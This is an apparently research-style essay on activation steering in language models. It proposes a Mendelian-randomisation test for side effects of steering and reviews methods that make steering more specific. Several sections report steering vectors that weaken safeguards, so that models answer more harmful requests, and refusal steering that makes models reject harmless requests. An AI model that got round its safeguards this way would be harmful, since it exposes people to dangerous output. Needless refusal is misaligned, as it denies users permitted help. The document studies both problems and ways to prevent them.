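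No published study appears to have used MR-Egger on a language model, so applying it to steering is only a proposal. The closest work uses other causal methods. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, steer with SAE features to produce versions of a text that differ in, say, civility, so that researchers can measure how readers respond. They warn that steering is rarely "surgical" and tends to change related features too, so they use a description of the text to adjust statistically for the rest of its content. A very detailed description would reveal which versions were steered, leaving no comparable unsteered ones, so they first remove information about the steered feature from it.

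*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) measures how much of a concept's effect on the answer passes through each attention head, then steers the heads that carry the most. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, also treat steering as a search for the internal steps through which a cause acts.

### From genetic variants to steering directions

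The translation from genetics is fairly direct:

| | Genetics | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Genetic variants | Steering directions |
| Exposure | LDL cholesterol | A probe's reading of the intended concept, such as politeness |
| Outcome | Heart disease | A score for another behaviour, such as agreeing with mistakes |
| Horizontal pleiotropy | A variant also raises blood pressure | A direction also weakens fact-checking |
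| Who assigns the instrument | Inheritance | The experimenter |

A researcher could run the test in six steps:

1. Collect perhaps 50 directions that change the concept by different amounts. They could be SAE features or differences of means from separate sets of prompts. Drop near-duplicates, as geneticists drop variants that people tend to inherit together.
2. Steer with each direction and measure the change in the probe reading. This is the exposure effect.
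3. Steer again on different prompts and measure the change in the behaviour score. This is the outcome effect.
4. If a direction lowers the probe reading, replace it with its opposite.
5. Fit a line to the outcome effects against the exposure effects, giving more weight to the more precise outcome effects, and test whether its intercept differs from zero. For J directions, *Extending the MR-Egger method for multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2017) uses a t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom.
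6. Measure the scatter around the line with Cochran's Q, calculate I², and repeat the analysis without each direction in turn.

Step 3 uses separate prompts because the two measurements could otherwise share errors. For example, an answer that happens to be unusually warm might raise both the probe reading and the behaviour score. Bowden advises against MR-Egger when both genetic effects come from the same people. Steering researchers can avoid this problem by using more prompts, whereas geneticists need a second large study.

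New prompts also help with the winner's curse if the researcher uses them to remeasure the chosen directions' effects on the probe before fitting the line. In one set of simulations in *Modified Egger Intercept Tests for Detecting Horizontal Pleiotropy* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026), the winner's curse and measurement error raised the intercept test's false-positive rate to 14.8%, instead of the intended 5%.

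In genetics, step 4 only relabels the data, because counting the other allele reverses both effects exactly. In steering, reversing the direction requires a new experiment, because the model's response may not reverse exactly. The sign of a difference of means is also arbitrary, since the researcher chooses which set of prompts to subtract. Dudbridge and colleagues object that MR-Egger's result depends on such choices, and their objection therefore applies to steering too.

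### Side paths that cancel out

A side path is any route from the steering to the behaviour that bypasses the concept. In this invented example, each unit of politeness raises agreement with mistakes by 0.5, and all four directions also have a side path.

| Direction | Exposure effect | Effect through politeness | Effect by the side path | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
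| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | +0.4 | 2.4 |

The average outcome effect is 1.25 and the average exposure effect is 2.5. The fitted slope is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5, which is correct, and the intercept is 1.25 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0. The intercept test therefore doesn't detect the side path, even though that path supplies almost half of direction 1's effect.

The intercept test has no power against balanced pleiotropy, as Ma and colleagues explain, so more precise measurements wouldn't help. Cochran's Q would reveal this pleiotropy. If each outcome effect had a standard error of 0.1, Q would be 64, above the 7.8 threshold for significance with four directions.

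The local linear account predicts this kind of balance for random directions. A behaviour's gradient has one part parallel to the probe's direction and one perpendicular to it. Moving along the perpendicular part changes the behaviour without changing the probe reading, and a random direction is as likely to push against that part as along it. The side paths would therefore average out to about zero, however strong they were. Directions built from prompts, however, may share an impurity. If every set of polite prompts is also long-winded, for example, the side paths will tend to have the same sign, which the intercept test may detect.

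Effects can also cancel within a single direction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a large steering dose can act directly on the token a model uses to answer. Researchers often swap the answer labels in half of the prompts, so "A" means one action in half of them and the other action in the rest. If steering makes the model 30 percentage points more likely to write "A", it makes the first action 30 points more likely in one half and 30 points less likely in the other, so the average is zero and steering appears to have no effect. Analysing the two halves separately would reveal the effect.

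Even when side paths don't cancel, the test needs many directions to detect them. In the four-direction example, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept runs from about −3 to 3, which is wider than any effect in the table. With 52 directions whose exposure effects are spread evenly over the same four values, and side paths that average 0.2 and typically differ from that average by 0.4, the intercept's standard error would be about 0.14, and the test would detect the average side path only about 30% of the time. Scoring more prompts wouldn't help much, because most of the scatter comes from real differences between the directions.

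Results from genetics also suggest caution when using the intercept test with only a few dozen instruments. Ma and colleagues tested 249 blood measures as possible causes of type 2 diabetes. After correction for multiple tests, the ordinary intercept test detected no significant pleiotropy for any of them, while Cochran's Q detected excess scatter for 247. The intercept test used an average of 49 variants, about the number of working directions Ong and colleagues had for each model. A modified version, which could use an average of 318 variants, detected pleiotropy for 106 of the measures.

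### Side paths that grow with the push

Cochran's Q doesn't help if the side paths grow in proportion to the exposure effects. Keep the true effect at 0.5 and let each side path be 0.2 times the exposure effect:

| Direction | Exposure effect | Effect through politeness | Effect by the side path | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
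| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The points lie exactly on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7. The intercept is zero, so the test passes even though the researcher overestimates the effect of politeness by 40%. Q detects nothing because the points have no scatter. Every ratio is 0.7, so the weighted median is also wrong. Reversing the sign of any direction doesn't change the line.

A formula from Ma and colleagues shows how the intercept can miss side paths that all have the same sign. When the exposure effects are known precisely, the intercept is proportional to

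(average side path × variance of exposure effects) − (covariance of side paths and exposure effects × average exposure effect)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 0. The first term is the signal the test is meant to detect, and the second cancels it because the InSIDE assumption fails. Partial cancellation is also possible and makes side paths harder to detect.

Steering is likely to produce something close to this pattern, because stronger steering tends to change everything more. Under the linear account, steering with one direction at four doses would reproduce the table exactly, so different doses of one direction can't serve as separate instruments.

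Giving every direction the same length removes only part of the problem. Some directions disturb later layers more than others of the same length, and a single shared pattern accounts for most of the variation in side effects. If pushing towards elaborate answers raises both the politeness reading and agreement with mistakes, directions that push harder that way will have larger exposure effects and larger side paths. The researcher can't solve this by adjusting the doses until every direction moves the probe equally, because MR-Egger can't fit a slope unless the exposure effects differ.

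Nonlinear responses cause other errors. If the side path is 0.05 times the square of the exposure effect, the four outcome effects become 0.55, 1.2, 1.95 and 2.8. The slope is 0.75 and the intercept is −0.25, although every side path is positive. The intercept does indicate a problem, but a researcher who took it as the average side path would get the sign wrong. Side effects that grow faster than the dose are plausible. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a finding that weak steering can preserve general performance, while stronger steering increasingly degrades it.

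A model may also counteract the steering partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues) reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returned to the task after steering had pulled it away, even though the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. The recovery seems to depend partly on 26 SAE features, since removing them made it 25% less common. A steering effect measured over the first sentence may therefore differ from one measured over the whole answer.

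If the researcher suspects a particular side path, multivariable MR can include it as a second exposure. Suppose each unit of answer length raises agreement with mistakes by 0.2, and the four directions raise length by 2, 1, 4 and 3 units. The outcome effects are then 0.9, 1.2, 2.3 and 2.6. MR-Egger with politeness alone estimates its effect as 0.62, but a regression on both politeness and length recovers the true effects, 0.5 for politeness and 0.2 for length. If the directions had raised length by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, no regression could have separated length from politeness. The researcher needs directions that change the two in different proportions and can build more of them if necessary, whereas a geneticist is limited to existing variants.

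### Does the probe measure the cause?

Unlike a blood test for cholesterol, which measures a known substance, a probe reading may not measure anything the model uses. Adding a direction d to the residual stream changes a linear probe's reading at that layer by the dose times w·d, where w is the probe's weights, even if every later component ignores the change. Reading the probe at a later layer doesn't fully solve the problem, because later layers still carry the added vector. The researcher could instead run the probe on an unsteered copy of the model as it reads the finished answer, but this would measure only the politeness that appears in the text.

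Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a similar caution in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* about their probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so. A lower probe reading means less recognition only if the probe captures that recognition correctly and the model represents it linearly.

A probe can also combine several things that have different effects. Suppose the politeness reading adds up courteous phrases and softened disagreement, but only softened disagreement makes the model accept mistakes. One direction might raise the reading by 2 by adding "please" and "thank you", and another might raise it by 2 by softening disagreement. Only the second would make the model accept mistakes, so there is no single effect of politeness for the slope to estimate. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) shows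 that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, such a mixture produces the same data as a single cause with horizontal pleiotropy, except for rare combinations of effects. A failed MR-Egger test could therefore mean that the probe is too coarse, even if the directions affect the outcome only through the things the probe measures.

The steering directions are similarly ambiguous. As Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, many different vectors can change a trait about equally, so a vector that makes the model polite may not be the direction the model uses for politeness.

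They also compared two vectors computed from the same activations, the difference of means and the direction along which the activations varied most. Across five traits and two models, the cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The sentiment vectors in Llama had the lowest similarity, and their scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. Their scores would also be close if neither vector changed sentiment much, so this pair is weaker evidence than its low similarity suggests.

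Outputs can differ even when trait scores are equal. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the next-token logits a distance of 44 from their unsteered values, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them a further 41. For truthfulness, steering moved them 113 and the perpendicular vector moved them a further 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the logits differently, pointing out that replacing the steering vector with a random one shifted the logits further than adding a perpendicular one did. But replacement removes one vector and adds another, so a larger shift is expected. For formality in Llama, steering alone shifted the logits by 119 and the perpendicular vector shifted them by 64. If those shifts were at right angles, removing one and adding the other would shift the logits by 135, close to the 137 measured for replacement. The perpendicular vectors therefore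 seem to have been about as disruptive as random ones.

Vectors of this kind allow a check that is hard to do in genetics. An experimenter can add a vector that leaves the politeness reading unchanged and see whether the model's agreement with mistakes changes, whereas MR-Egger extrapolates to zero exposure. If the probe captures politeness fully, any change must come from a side path. However, the original steering direction may have a different side path from the added vector.

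### Holding the concept fixed

Ordinary confounding isn't a problem in steering, because the experimenter decides when to steer and can run the same prompts with and without it, so the two sets of runs don't differ in advance. But a steering direction can still act on an internal state that affects both the probe reading and the behaviour. Feng and colleagues point out that when steering changes two behaviours together, we can't tell from the change alone whether one led to the other or the vector overlapped with both.

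An experimenter can test for a side path directly by steering the model while holding its representation of politeness at the unsteered value. If agreement with mistakes still rises, steering probably affects it through something other than politeness. This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace one component's output with its output from another run and record how the answer changes.

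Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) say in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time isn't enough. In an invented example, a is the strength of steering and b is the level of politeness, which normally equals a. The outcome could be a + b in one model, and a + b + a(b − a) in another that includes an interaction.

| Experiment | a | b | Outcome without interaction | Outcome with interaction |
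|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer and let politeness follow | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise politeness alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steer and hold politeness at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two models. It gives a side path of 1 in one model and 0 in the other. With the interaction, politeness also has no fixed effect, since raising it from 0 to 1 adds 1 without steering and 2 with steering. MR-Egger, however, assumes the effect is the same for all instruments.

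Kadu and colleagues detect such interactions with a four-point contrast. In the example, the contrast is the outcome when steering and politeness both change, minus the outcomes when each changes alone, plus the outcome when neither changes. It equals 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 without the interaction and 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 with it.

Their mathematical analysis covers interactions that a cubic formula can describe. When components are connected linearly, patching them one at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of this class of formulas for two components, and 71% for five. In 185 runs on real models, one-at-a-time patching was never completely insensitive to this class. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction suggested by the connection between the two components was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both together.

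Kadu and colleagues then tested two attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete sentences with the right name. When they set the later head's output themselves, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size in the median run, and the largest change within a typical run was 17%. The two heads' effects were nearly additive, which is encouraging for experiments that hold one component fixed. The evidence comes from one circuit in a small, old model, and they call it exploratory because their comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

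Holding politeness fixed is harder than fixing the output of one attention head. If the probe misses part of how the model represents politeness, that part will still change, and its effect on agreement will look like the effect of a side path. The intervention may also create new effects. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, where they can activate normally inactive circuits. This can be harmless, but it can also produce misleading support for the researcher's hypothesis.

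Finding no change can mislead too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes how a model's behaviour may have several causes, each sufficient on its own. If politeness and flattery can each make the model agree with a mistake, removing only one leaves the agreement in place, and a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters.

Researchers also can't always join separate findings into a chain. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, evidence that steering raises politeness, and that politeness raises agreement with mistakes, doesn't prove that steering raises agreement, so researchers have to measure the whole path from steering to agreement.

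### What the test could add

Comparing many directions can refute a claim about mechanism that testing one direction can't. In the earlier example of concision, a direction's effect on omitted caveats is always 0.6 times its effect on concision, but the ratio for bullet points varies. It is 0.3 for the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), 0.5 for (1, 0, 0) and 0 for (0, 1, 0.4). From this variation, a researcher could reject the claim that concision alone produces the bullet points. The constant ratio for caveats would still be compatible with a shared cause.

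A researcher could try the MR-Egger test on the cross-effect matrices that Ong and colleagues have already measured, treating one behaviour as the exposure and another as the outcome. This would require no new steering and no probe. The two sets of effects would have to come from different prompts, and a halo effect in the judge's ratings could still link them.

Ong and colleagues reasoned similarly when they tested whether changes in answer length caused the other side effects. This approach could also test Yap's conclusion that five directions all affect one disposition, though it would need many more than five directions.

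A developer who wants to know whether one feature has side effects would learn little from the intercept, because it is an average over all the directions and can stay close to zero even if that feature has a harmful side path. The feature's own outcome effect, from step 3, is more informative. It includes both vertical and horizontal pleiotropy, and measuring it doesn't require a probe, the InSIDE assumption or any other directions. But it covers only one behaviour, at one dose and on one set of prompts, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement for every other behaviour that matters.

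## Can steering be made more specific?

Developers can make steering more specific if they know which behaviour they want to protect. In the strongest result so far, researchers reduced the damage one steering direction did to a model's safeguards by about 90%, although they measured few other behaviours. Attempts to protect all other behaviours at once have achieved less.

### Choosing a direction under constraints

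A developer steering with a single fixed feature can change only the steering strength. Under the local linear account, this scales the intended effect and every side effect by the same factor, so it doesn't make the steering more specific. Screening other features may turn up a better one.

A developer who can choose any direction v has more room. To raise behaviour A by one point per unit of dose and leave B alone, v must satisfy two equations involving their gradients, g_A and g_B:

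g_A · v = 1 and g_B · v = 0

A solution exists unless g_A is a multiple of g_B. If g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (0.8, 0.6), the first equation makes the first number of v equal to 1. The second then requires 0.8 + 0.6v₂ = 0, so v₂ is −1.33 and v has a length of 1.67. Without the second equation, the developer could use (1, 0), which has a length of 1 and the same effect on A, but also raises B by 0.8.

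With many protected behaviours, a solution exists unless g_A is a weighted sum of their gradients. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and protecting 66 behaviours constrains at most 66 of them, so exact solutions should usually exist. The shortest one is found by subtracting from g_A the weighted sum of the protected gradients that is closest to it, then dividing the remainder r by its squared length. In the example, r = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48), and dividing by 0.36 gives (1, −1.33) again.

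The required length depends on how much the gradients overlap. If g_A has length 1:

| Cosine similarity of g_A and g_B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest v | 1 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 3.20 | 7.09 |

The length of a push matters because of curvature, which the linear account leaves out. A push 1.67 times as long could cause errors about 2.8 times as large. A longer push also tends to cause larger changes in behaviours that nobody listed.

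A direction that protects B on one prompt may not protect it on another, because the gradients change with the text. If g_B is (0.6, 0.8) on a second prompt, the same v lowers B by 0.47. The developer could add an equation for the second prompt, but in this two-number example no direction would satisfy all the equations. A real model's activations have more dimensions, so a solution can still exist, but each new equation either lengthens the shortest solution or leaves it unchanged.

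Vertical pleiotropy sets a firmer limit. If B changes only because A does, g_B is a multiple of g_A, and no direction changes A without changing B. If B also responds to something else, such a direction may exist, but it works by offsetting A's effect on B. In the example, g_B equals 0.8 × g_A + (0, 0.6), which could mean that each point of A raises B by 0.8. Steering with v leaves that effect in place and lowers B by 0.8 along another path, so B stays level only as long as the two effects cancel.

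### Why perpendicular directions still interfere

A common shortcut is to make the steering directions for different behaviours perpendicular to one another. Like a forecast from cosine similarity, this compares v with d_B, the direction used to steer towards B, when it should compare v with the gradient g_B. Suppose d_B is (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) is perpendicular to d_B but still raises B by 0.8. The direction (1, −1.33) leaves B roughly unchanged, but its cosine similarity with d_B is −0.8, so a rule requiring perpendicular directions would exclude it.

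Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the shortcut on the Big Five personality traits. They computed a steering direction for each trait and adjusted the directions in several ways, the strictest of which made all five exactly perpendicular. They then steered each trait up and down while the model answered a personality questionnaire, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down in Llama 3 8B, using the perpendicular directions.

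| Steered towards | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | −3.1 | 2.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.6 | 2.9 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 1.4 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.9 |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.6 | 3.3 | −1.4 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.9 |

Steering towards openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Across the table, the average side effect was about 70% as large as the average intended effect. Making the directions perpendicular had barely reduced the side effects. The largest side effect of each direction averaged 3.1 points before the adjustment and 2.9 after it. In Ministral 8B, this average fell from 2.6 to 2.2.

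The experiment may overstate how entangled the traits are. The largest possible difference on this scale is 4 points, so the doses were strong. The halo effect might also lead a judge to rate one cheerful answer as extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable. Each score seems to come from only eight to ten questions. The adjustment was mild, since the perpendicular directions kept 83–94% of the original signal. Bhandari and colleagues measured no behaviours beyond the five traits and fluency. Fluency was worse than in unadjusted steering, but the unadjusted scores came from their earlier study.

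Directions can also be fairly specific without being perpendicular. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between directions for nervousness and carelessness, yet steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. This evidence comes from a single pair of traits.

Subtracting one direction from another has also had mixed results. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from steering vectors that had weakened models' safeguards. This did not fully restore safety in Qwen2.5-7B, and it reduced the vectors' intended effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

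### Choosing directions by their measured effects

A better approach is to measure the effects of steering directions and choose one accordingly. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) describe an early version, SAE-Targeted Steering, in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. To measure a vector's effect, they steered Gemma-2-2B with it and ran the resulting text through the unsteered model. They then used an SAE to compute the average activation of each of 16,384 features on that text, and subtracted the averages for unsteered text.

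For example, one feature was active on months in dates such as "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

The researchers repeated the measurement for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the changes in all the features from a steering vector x. The column M_j contains the slopes for feature j, so it serves as an estimated gradient. To target feature j, they steered along

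s = M_j/|M_j| − Mb/|Mb|

after rescaling s to length 1. The first term is the direction that raises feature j most for its length. The second counteracts b, the part of the predicted change that is the same for every steering vector.

Neither term requires the other features to stay unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues also tried something close to the constrained solution, using a pseudoinverse to find the vector whose predicted effects came nearest to raising feature j alone. This method scored 0.12 on average, compared with 0.36 for their formula. Features outnumbered the dimensions of the residual stream by about seven to one, so no vector could keep all the others unchanged, and solving for many small effects at once probably magnified the errors in M.

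They attribute the simpler formula's success to how they set the doses. They chose each vector's dose so that it worsened the model's predictions by a fixed amount. A direction that disturbed many features therefore got a small dose and appeared to have little effect on any one of them. As a result, M favoured less disruptive directions, even though the formula did not explicitly require this.

The scores come from nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger. Another language model rated 256 short passages per setting on how coherent they were and whether they were on topic. The researchers rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. The table gives the average score at each method's best dose.

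| Model | Difference of means | SAE feature | SAE-Targeted Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The advantage was less consistent in the larger model, where the difference of means won on four topics and tied on one.

These scores measured only one side effect, loss of coherence. At high steering strength, the London vector produced text almost entirely about fashion and art exhibitions in London, a narrowing that a rating for mentioning London would not detect. Results were similar with a different opening prompt, but no experiment tested whether steering affected accuracy, tone or safeguards. Both models were also base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

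### Avoiding changes that ordinary text makes costly

COAST, short for collateral-damage minimizing activation steering, aims to protect a model's behaviour in general, without a list of behaviours. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They rescale the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1, then look for a new activation x that minimises

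(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and d · x = c

The number c sets how closely the new activation must align with the steering direction. The matrix Σ is the second moment of the model's activations, the average product of each pair of their entries, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 tokens of web text. It penalizes changes more along directions that are often or strongly active in ordinary text. For example, if the second moment is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a change of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second.

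If changes in all directions are penalized equally, the best solution is to rotate h straight towards d. This older method, called Slerp, also keeps the activation's length unchanged. COAST can reach the same alignment with d by a different route.

Web text may be a poor guide to which changes matter. A feature that helps a model refuse dangerous requests may rarely be active there, so Σ would give it little weight. Low-penalty directions also tend to be ones along which activations seldom vary, so even a small push could take the model outside its usual range. A developer could estimate Σ from other text, but would then be choosing which behaviors to protect.

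Nguyen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether COAST protects safeguards. To assess side effects, they measured perplexity and accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. COAST preserved up to 20% more accuracy than adding a vector did at the same rate of steering success.

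Most of that advantage seems to come from rotating the activation instead of adding to it. COAST's accuracy differed from Slerp's by −0.25 to +0.33 percentage points, and its steering success by −0.7 to +2.1 points. In the Qwen model, both methods succeeded less than 8% of the time, so it is less impressive that they preserved accuracy there.

The results were probably so similar because COAST started from the Slerp solution and took a single optimisation step. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the best solution in the limit of many tiny steps, but the experiments didn't test that case.

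They also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between the quantity COAST minimises and benchmark accuracy. However, the points came from steering one model at different strengths, and stronger steering would increase the measured damage and reduce accuracy even if Σ gave the wrong weights. COAST preserved accuracy on unseen data, since neither the web text nor the steering direction came from the benchmarks, but Slerp preserved it about as well.

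### Protecting a named behaviour

Aravindan and colleagues protect one behaviour at a time by optimising the steering vector on two sets of prompts. Their method, OPIUM, starts from an ordinary difference of means v_A and adjusts v to reduce

|z(v) − z(v_A)|² on target prompts + λ|z(v) − z(0)|² on protected prompts

Here z is the model's state at a later layer, at the last token of the prompt. The first term is small when the model behaves as if v_A were steering it, and the second is small when the model behaves as if it were not being steered. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The optimisation needs only 32 prompts of each kind and doesn't change the model's weights.

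If the model responded to v identically on both sets of prompts, no vector could satisfy both terms. OPIUM therefore depends on the gradients differing between contexts, the same variation that makes a fixed constraint unreliable. It also keeps v the same length as v_A, so it can't compensate for a constraint by lengthening v. In the earlier example, shortening (1, −1.33) to length 1 gives (0.6, −0.8), which still leaves B unchanged but raises A by only 0.6.

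In one test, the target was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Ordinary steering increased the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM returned that share to about the unsteered level or below while keeping most of the intended effect. The harmful requests were not used to optimise the vector. The same approach also worked in Llama 3.1 8B.

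A second test reversed the problem. Steering towards refusal made the models safer, but they also rejected more harmless requests.

| | Harmless requests answered in full | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
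| OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

In Qwen, OPIUM did better than the unsteered model in both columns, which reducing the strength of the refusal vector would be unlikely to achieve. But it kept only about a quarter of the original safety gain. In Llama, both of OPIUM's results were close to halfway between those of no steering and the refusal vector, so halving the vector's strength might have worked just as well.

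These tests covered safety and needless refusals, but not general abilities, fluency or other behaviours. Aravindan and colleagues point out that the two objectives can conflict. If the aim is to make a model answer in French, its refusals should be in French too, but matching the unsteered model on harmful requests would pull them towards English.

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the model as well as the steering vector. Their method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, replaces the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates a computation instead of rebuilding its input. This one turns the MLP's input into a sparse list of features, then uses them to produce the output.

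The researchers train the replacement with a temporary steering vector that acts on 256 of its features. Training has three aims:

- With steering on, the target behaviour should become stronger.
- With steering on, the model should respond to protected prompts as the original model does without steering.
- With steering off, the model should behave like the original on all kinds of prompt.

They then freeze the replacement, discard the temporary vector and compute a new steering direction by any method. Earlier methods look for a good direction among the features a model already has, whereas this approach trains new features that should be easier to steer without disturbing the protected behaviour.

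Yu and colleagues used corrigibility as the target and took all the protected prompts from one collection of harmful requests. They tested three other collections, which held 1,073 requests in all. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered, first with its original layer and then with the replacement.

| Steering method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
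| None | 11.4 → 10.9 | 17.2 → 16.3 | 10.9 → 11.1 |
| Difference of means | 45.9 → 14.5 | 25.8 → 14.4 | 32.8 → 12.3 |
| Vector trained only on the target | 42.5 → 14.4 | 20.4 → 15.4 | 35.0 → 12.9 |
| OPIUM | 38.9 → 13.8 | 17.4 → 16.5 | 26.3 → 12.4 |

The protection clearly extended to unseen requests. It also helped steering methods that do nothing to preserve safety themselves.

The first figures in the last row come from an independent test of OPIUM. In Llama, OPIUM removed nearly all the damage done by the difference of means, but only 20–30% of it in the Gemma models. It did little better in Gemma on requests from the same collection as its training prompts, so the weak result there wasn't mainly due to a failure to generalise.

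The replacement also weakened steering. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference of means raised the probability of corrigible answers by 3.2 percentage points with the original layer, but by only 1.0 with the replacement. The side effect on harmful requests fell much further, from 34.4 points to 3.6, so weaker steering can explain only part of the improvement. The trade-off was better in Gemma-3-12B, where the intended effect fell from 8.3 points to 5.9 and the side effect from 21.9 to 1.2.

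Installing the replacement raised the probability of corrigible answers in Gemma-3-12B from 73.2% to 78.2% even with steering off, although training was supposed to leave the unsteered model unchanged. Effects also varied within the target behaviour, which the averages don't show. In Gemma-3-4B, steering with the replacement made the model more willing to accept changes that would make it less helpful, honest and harmless, but slightly less willing than the unsteered model to accept changes that would improve those qualities.

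The tests did not cover needless refusals, general abilities or fluency. This is a serious gap, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. The researchers also didn't reword the harmful requests to get round the safeguards, so robustness specificity remains untested. They trained each replacement with corrigibility as the target, so we don't know whether the replacements would protect safety when someone steers towards another trait, such as concision.

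### Steering fewer components

Another way to limit side effects might be to change less of the model. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* uses pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" to decide which attention heads to steer. The researchers run the prose prompt but give one head the output it would have produced for the verse prompt. They then calculate

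log probability of the verse answer − log probability of the prose answer

A head gets a high score if this swap makes the verse answer relatively likely. The score uses the whole answer, which suits concepts like verse that no single word reveals. After scoring every head, the researchers steer the top few per cent together.

The experiments covered three tasks (verse, refusal and less flattering feedback) on three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge gave it top marks for the concept, fluency and relevance. Averaged over all tasks, doses and numbers of heads, the method's success rate was 40%, compared with 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for heads chosen at random.

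With the best settings, the difference of means did far better, succeeding on 94–100% of prompts in eight of the nine combinations of model and task while steering fewer than 10% of the heads. But the researchers had used those 50 prompts per task to choose the heads and compute the vectors. On new prompts, success ranged from 10% to 30% for less flattering feedback, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.

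Selecting heads precisely wasn't always necessary, even on the original prompts. Steering a random 3% of heads could produce critical feedback every time, and for some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a selected few.

The study measured no side effects other than changes in fluency, relevance and MMLU, so the new prompts tested whether steering still worked but not whether other behaviours stayed the same. Changing fewer heads doesn't guarantee fewer side effects, because heads are scored only on how much they affect the target, and a high-scoring head may affect other behaviours too. A developer could instead favour heads that have a large effect on the target and little effect on protected behaviours, but would first have to decide which behaviours to protect.
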